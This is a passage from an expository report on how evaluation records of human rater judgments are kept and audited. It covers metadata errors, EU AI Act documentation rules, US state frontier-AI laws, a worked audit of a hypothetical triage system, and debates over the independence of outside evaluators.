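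Such scores would discourage authors from treating the form as a formality, but they would also depend on judgment and share its usual problems. In the CroissantMiner project, raters agreed least about some of the fields that matter here, including the analysis of labels, and the automated judge was lenient. A quality score should therefore be recorded with its own date, rubric version and scorer.

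A more basic objection is that a field can be complete, well written and false. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* checks which responsible-AI fields are present, so it catches omissions but not errors. The Croissant extension's own documentation contains such an error. Its entry for ROOTS, a huge collection of text for training language models, describes the dataset's biases in terms of safety ratings "for each conversation" and the limited choice of rater demographics. The passage is identical to the one for DICES and makes no sense for ROOTS. It would pass a check for empty fields, and it might also get a good score from a judge who assessed the prose without knowing the dataset.

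Software can introduce errors too. When Batzner and colleagues convert item-level results from lm-eval-harness, another common framework, the conversion gives any item with no numerical score a zero and marks it incorrect, though an empty field would be more accurate. If a model answered 80 of 100 items correctly and the scores for 10 others were missing, the converted file would show 20 failures instead of 10 failures and 10 unknowns.

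The best protection is to check descriptions against the data. If a Croissant file gives 104 raters and 350 conversations, a program can count the distinct rater codes and items in the table. It can also compare the stated collection period with the earliest and latest judgment dates, and the stated number of labels per item with the actual number. These checks would catch a passage copied from another dataset if it contained any figures, but they wouldn't show whether the raters understood their instructions. They are possible only if the project has kept the individual judgments.

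## The EU AI Act and US state laws: evaluation records that outsiders can check

The projects described so far mostly chose for themselves which judgments to keep. Some developers will soon have less choice, because laws in the European Union and three US states require them to document how they test AI or manage its risks. These laws contain detailed rules on documents and risk assessments but very little about the people whose judgments may inform them.

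The EU's AI Act goes furthest, and its strictest documentation rules cover *high-risk* systems. These include AI used for sensitive purposes listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and emergency triage, and AI safety components in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name.

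### What providers of high-risk systems must record

Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a system. The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation" among the steps that need proper management. Aggregation could include combining several raters' judgments into one label. Providers must also consider what their data are supposed to measure, which is not obvious for a label such as "harmful".

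Article 10 requires the data to be as free of errors as possible and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, which includes representing the people the system will affect. It does not require the raters to be representative. The requirement on errors is also hard to apply when careful raters split 60 to 40, because it depends on each item having a correct label.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, they include the system's version, the testing procedures, the metrics, and "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

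Annex IV mentions labeling procedures only in its entry on training data and requires only the "main characteristics" of test data, so a provider might say little about how people labeled the test data. An authority could object to that omission, because Article 11 requires the documentation to demonstrate compliance with Article 10, which covers test data.

The other gap concerns raters who judge a system's answers. Their verdicts are arguably test results rather than labels in the test data. If so, whether the provider must document each verdict depends on what counts as a "test log", which Annex IV does not define.

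Article 12 also requires logs, but the European Commission's *Article 12* page shows that these record events while a system is in operation. A triage system's log might show that it ranked a patient as urgent at 3:14 p.m., but not that three nurses had disagreed about a similar case during testing. The article requires logs to identify human checkers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. These checkers verify results in real cases during use and are not raters in an evaluation.

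Article 18 requires a provider to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*). This requirement does not cover individual judgments outside that documentation. Raters may also be able to have their data deleted under data-protection law.

None of these duties applies as of December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that appeared on EUR-Lex in July, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the amendment's preamble, compliance was more burdensome than expected because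 technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late.

### Separate duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that could affect the whole EU. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardized protocols and to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for 10 years. Providers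 of open-source models need not appoint one unless their models pose systemic risk.

Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not mention raters, even though someone or something has to decide whether a test succeeded. A provider could document the prompts and the success rate without recording who or what made those decisions.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws apply to developers of *frontier models*, the most powerful general-purpose models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template in which large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The bill version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk partly as a risk of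 contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A rater's finding that a chatbot is biased or gives mildly bad advice would usually fall outside these laws.

| Law | Applies from | What developers must write down | Who may see it | Names human judgments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Data practices, testing procedures, signed test reports | Authorities and designated inspection bodies | Labeling, but not raters |
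| EU, models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Evaluations, adversarial tests, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | No |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Risk framework, transparency reports, incidents | The public, with incident reports going to the state | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as California | The public, with incident reports going to the state | No |
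| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus an annual audit | The public and the state, with wider access for the auditor | No |

The San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers* reported that California's SB 53, as proposed, would have required companies to take part in third-party audits. The final law does not require this. New York softened its law before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

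Illinois is the first state to require audits. Large developers must hire an independent third party each year to check that they comply with the state's AI safety act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). The law also sets rules on access and on reporting, retaining and publishing the audit's results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

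Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a shift from trusting developers' own documents to verifying them independently. But an auditor who checks compliance may never test whether a particular safety claim is true. If a developer commits in its framework to having raters review 1,000 conversations before each release, the auditor can ask for proof that they did. The auditor has much less reason to ask about raters if the framework doesn't mention them.

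### Auditing a claim that raters found a model safe

Suppose a company sells an AI system that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. It reports that nurses judged 95% of the system's decisions safe. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Here the claim is about safety in emergency rooms, but the test measured nurses' opinions of the system's decisions in 200 written cases.

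Six nurses judged each case, which gave 1,200 judgments. The company discarded one judgment per case as careless and kept 1,000, of which 950 (95%) were "safe". An auditor who saw only the 95% could not tell whether the 50 "unsafe" judgments came from 50 cases with one objection each, so that a majority vote would pass every case, or from 10 cases that all five remaining nurses considered unsafe. The second result would be alarming in an emergency room.

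To decide whether the exclusions were justified, an auditor also needs the 200 discarded judgments and the company's reasons for discarding them. If 100 of the 200 were "unsafe", the share of "safe" judgments before the exclusions was 1,050 out of 1,200, or 87.5%.

The table shows how the EU's high-risk rules, once they apply, would treat the records for this claim. "Required" means the act requires the company to keep the record. "Within reach" means the test would normally produce the record and an authority could try to obtain it, but the act does not clearly require the company to keep it. "Left to the developer" means the record exists only if the company chose to create it.

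| Record | What it would help to check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| System version, test method and metrics | Whether the company tested the product it sells | Required |
| Dated, signed test report | Who vouched for the result, and when | Required |
| Main characteristics of the test cases | Whether the cases resemble real patients | Required |
| Full cases and the system's decisions | Whether new nurses reach similar verdicts | Within reach |
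| Guidelines for the nurses | What "safe" meant | Within reach |
| Each judgment, with a rater code and date | Whether objections cluster in a few cases | Within reach |
| Discarded judgments and reasons | Whether exclusions improved the result | Within reach |
| Nurses' experience and background | Whose view the result represents | Left to the developer |
| Repeated judgments and anchor items | Noise and changes in the nurses' standard | Left to the developer |
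| Any AI drafts the nurses saw | Whether the nurses judged independently | Left to the developer |

Under a broad reading of "test logs", the individual judgments would also be required. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) supports such a reading because it treats test suites, thresholds and grading logic as part of a system's compliance evidence. When people do the grading, that logic includes their guidelines and the rule for combining their verdicts.

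An auditor's access also depends on who appointed them. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, oversees many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can inspect premises, copy records, ask staff for explanations and appoint independent auditors. It can also order a company to retain relevant data. Such an order could stop a company from deleting the nurses' judgments, but it could not recover judgments the company had already deleted or dates it had never recorded.

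A researcher or journalist has none of these powers. A high-risk system's technical documentation goes to authorities and to *notified bodies*, organizations that EU countries designate to assess certain products. If the claim concerned a frontier chatbot in Illinois, the public could read the developer's framework and the published audit results, but might never see the judgments behind them.

### When evaluators have access but no evidence

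In September 2026, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators far more access than these laws require. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states its objection in the title and asks how to ensure that the results will be useful. The objection applies strongly to human judgments, because even an evaluator with full access can't tell whether raters changed their standard if nobody dated their verdicts.

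Outsiders can also get some evidence without special access. Chen and colleagues studied voters' standards using only Chatbot Arena's public log. But outsiders cannot check the findings on individual problems in OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified.

Access is still valuable because some problems never appear in the final records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release misses dangers that arise earlier, while the company uses the model internally. It calls for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with the same access as employees. An embedded evaluator could notice, for example, that managers discarded unfavorable judgments before anyone entered them in the log. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the argument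 does not depend on who does the work.

Companies have only partly delivered this access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give evaluators.

AI evaluation is growing faster than confidence in it, according to reporting from October 2026. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports for NPR on doubts about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. In *Frontier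 AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

Evaluators have proposed standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods and the nature of their access.

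Critics consider the forum's rules too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in the forum's longer standard, AEF-1, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator whose former company offers to quadruple his salary while he is evaluating it, and who fears that the company will not invite him back if his report is unfavorable. A ban on payment for favorable findings would not remove that fear, and the same problem could arise in Illinois, where developers hire their own auditors.

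Good records make these conflicts less dangerous. If the evaluator of the triage system had to deposit all 1,200 judgments with a regulator, a second evaluator could recalculate the result. With only a signed report, everyone has to rely on the first evaluator's honesty.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some evaluation records. Rater guidelines can reveal how a company wants its product to behave, and test items may show what an unreleased model can do. Prompts that draw out dangerous instructions could help an attacker. Even harmless test questions become less useful after publication if models memorize them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

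Confidential inspection addresses many of these concerns. An inspector can examine the full table of judgments at the company, recalculate the result and publish only the conclusion, the method and any disagreements. A hash of the table, published beforehand, would reveal any later changes. The EU rules already follow part of this model. The AI Office may use information from its investigations only for the purposes of the act, and confidentiality rules cover trade secrets in the documentation for general-purpose models.

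The drawback is that the public must trust the inspector. Using several inspectors would help, and the AI Evaluator Forum, in its letter, asks companies to let evaluators say where their conclusions differ. Developers could also release low-risk items in full and publish only the label distribution for the rest. In the triage example, the distribution would show whether the objections were scattered or unanimous without revealing any case.

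Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. The EU will let smaller firms submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, and Illinois limits its audits to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Recording each judgment automatically costs little. Human inspection costs more, but an auditor can often check just a sample. If 50 of 1,000 stored judgments differ from what the raters actually entered, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor can detect the difference only by comparing the stored judgments with an independent record, such as the rating software's original log.

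### Tracing a decision and answering for it

An audit trail can show that nurse 14 called a case safe, that a manager discarded another nurse's objection, and that a director signed the report, but not which of them, if any, should face consequences when the system harms a patient.

The AI Act places the main responsibility on the provider. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider declares that the system meets the rules, and the declaration must state that it is issued under the provider's "sole responsibility" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider therefore can't avoid its duties by blaming a lenient rater. A rater code instead of a name is usually enough to trace a judgment, and raters may judge more honestly if they don't fear personal blame.

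A company can be held responsible for a failure even when nobody can trace its cause. The *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches by companies. A fine for missing documentation would punish the company but would not reveal which step of the evaluation went wrong.

Providers must keep technical documentation for 10 years, but the AI Office's enforcement powers expire five years after an infringement ends. The documentation might therefore reveal a breach when it is too late for the AI Office to impose a fine.

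The patient's rights concern the system's use more than its evaluation. A patient whom the triage system ranked too low could complain to an authority and, in many cases, get an explanation of the decision. The act does not give the patient a right to see how the nurses judged similar cases before the system went on sale.
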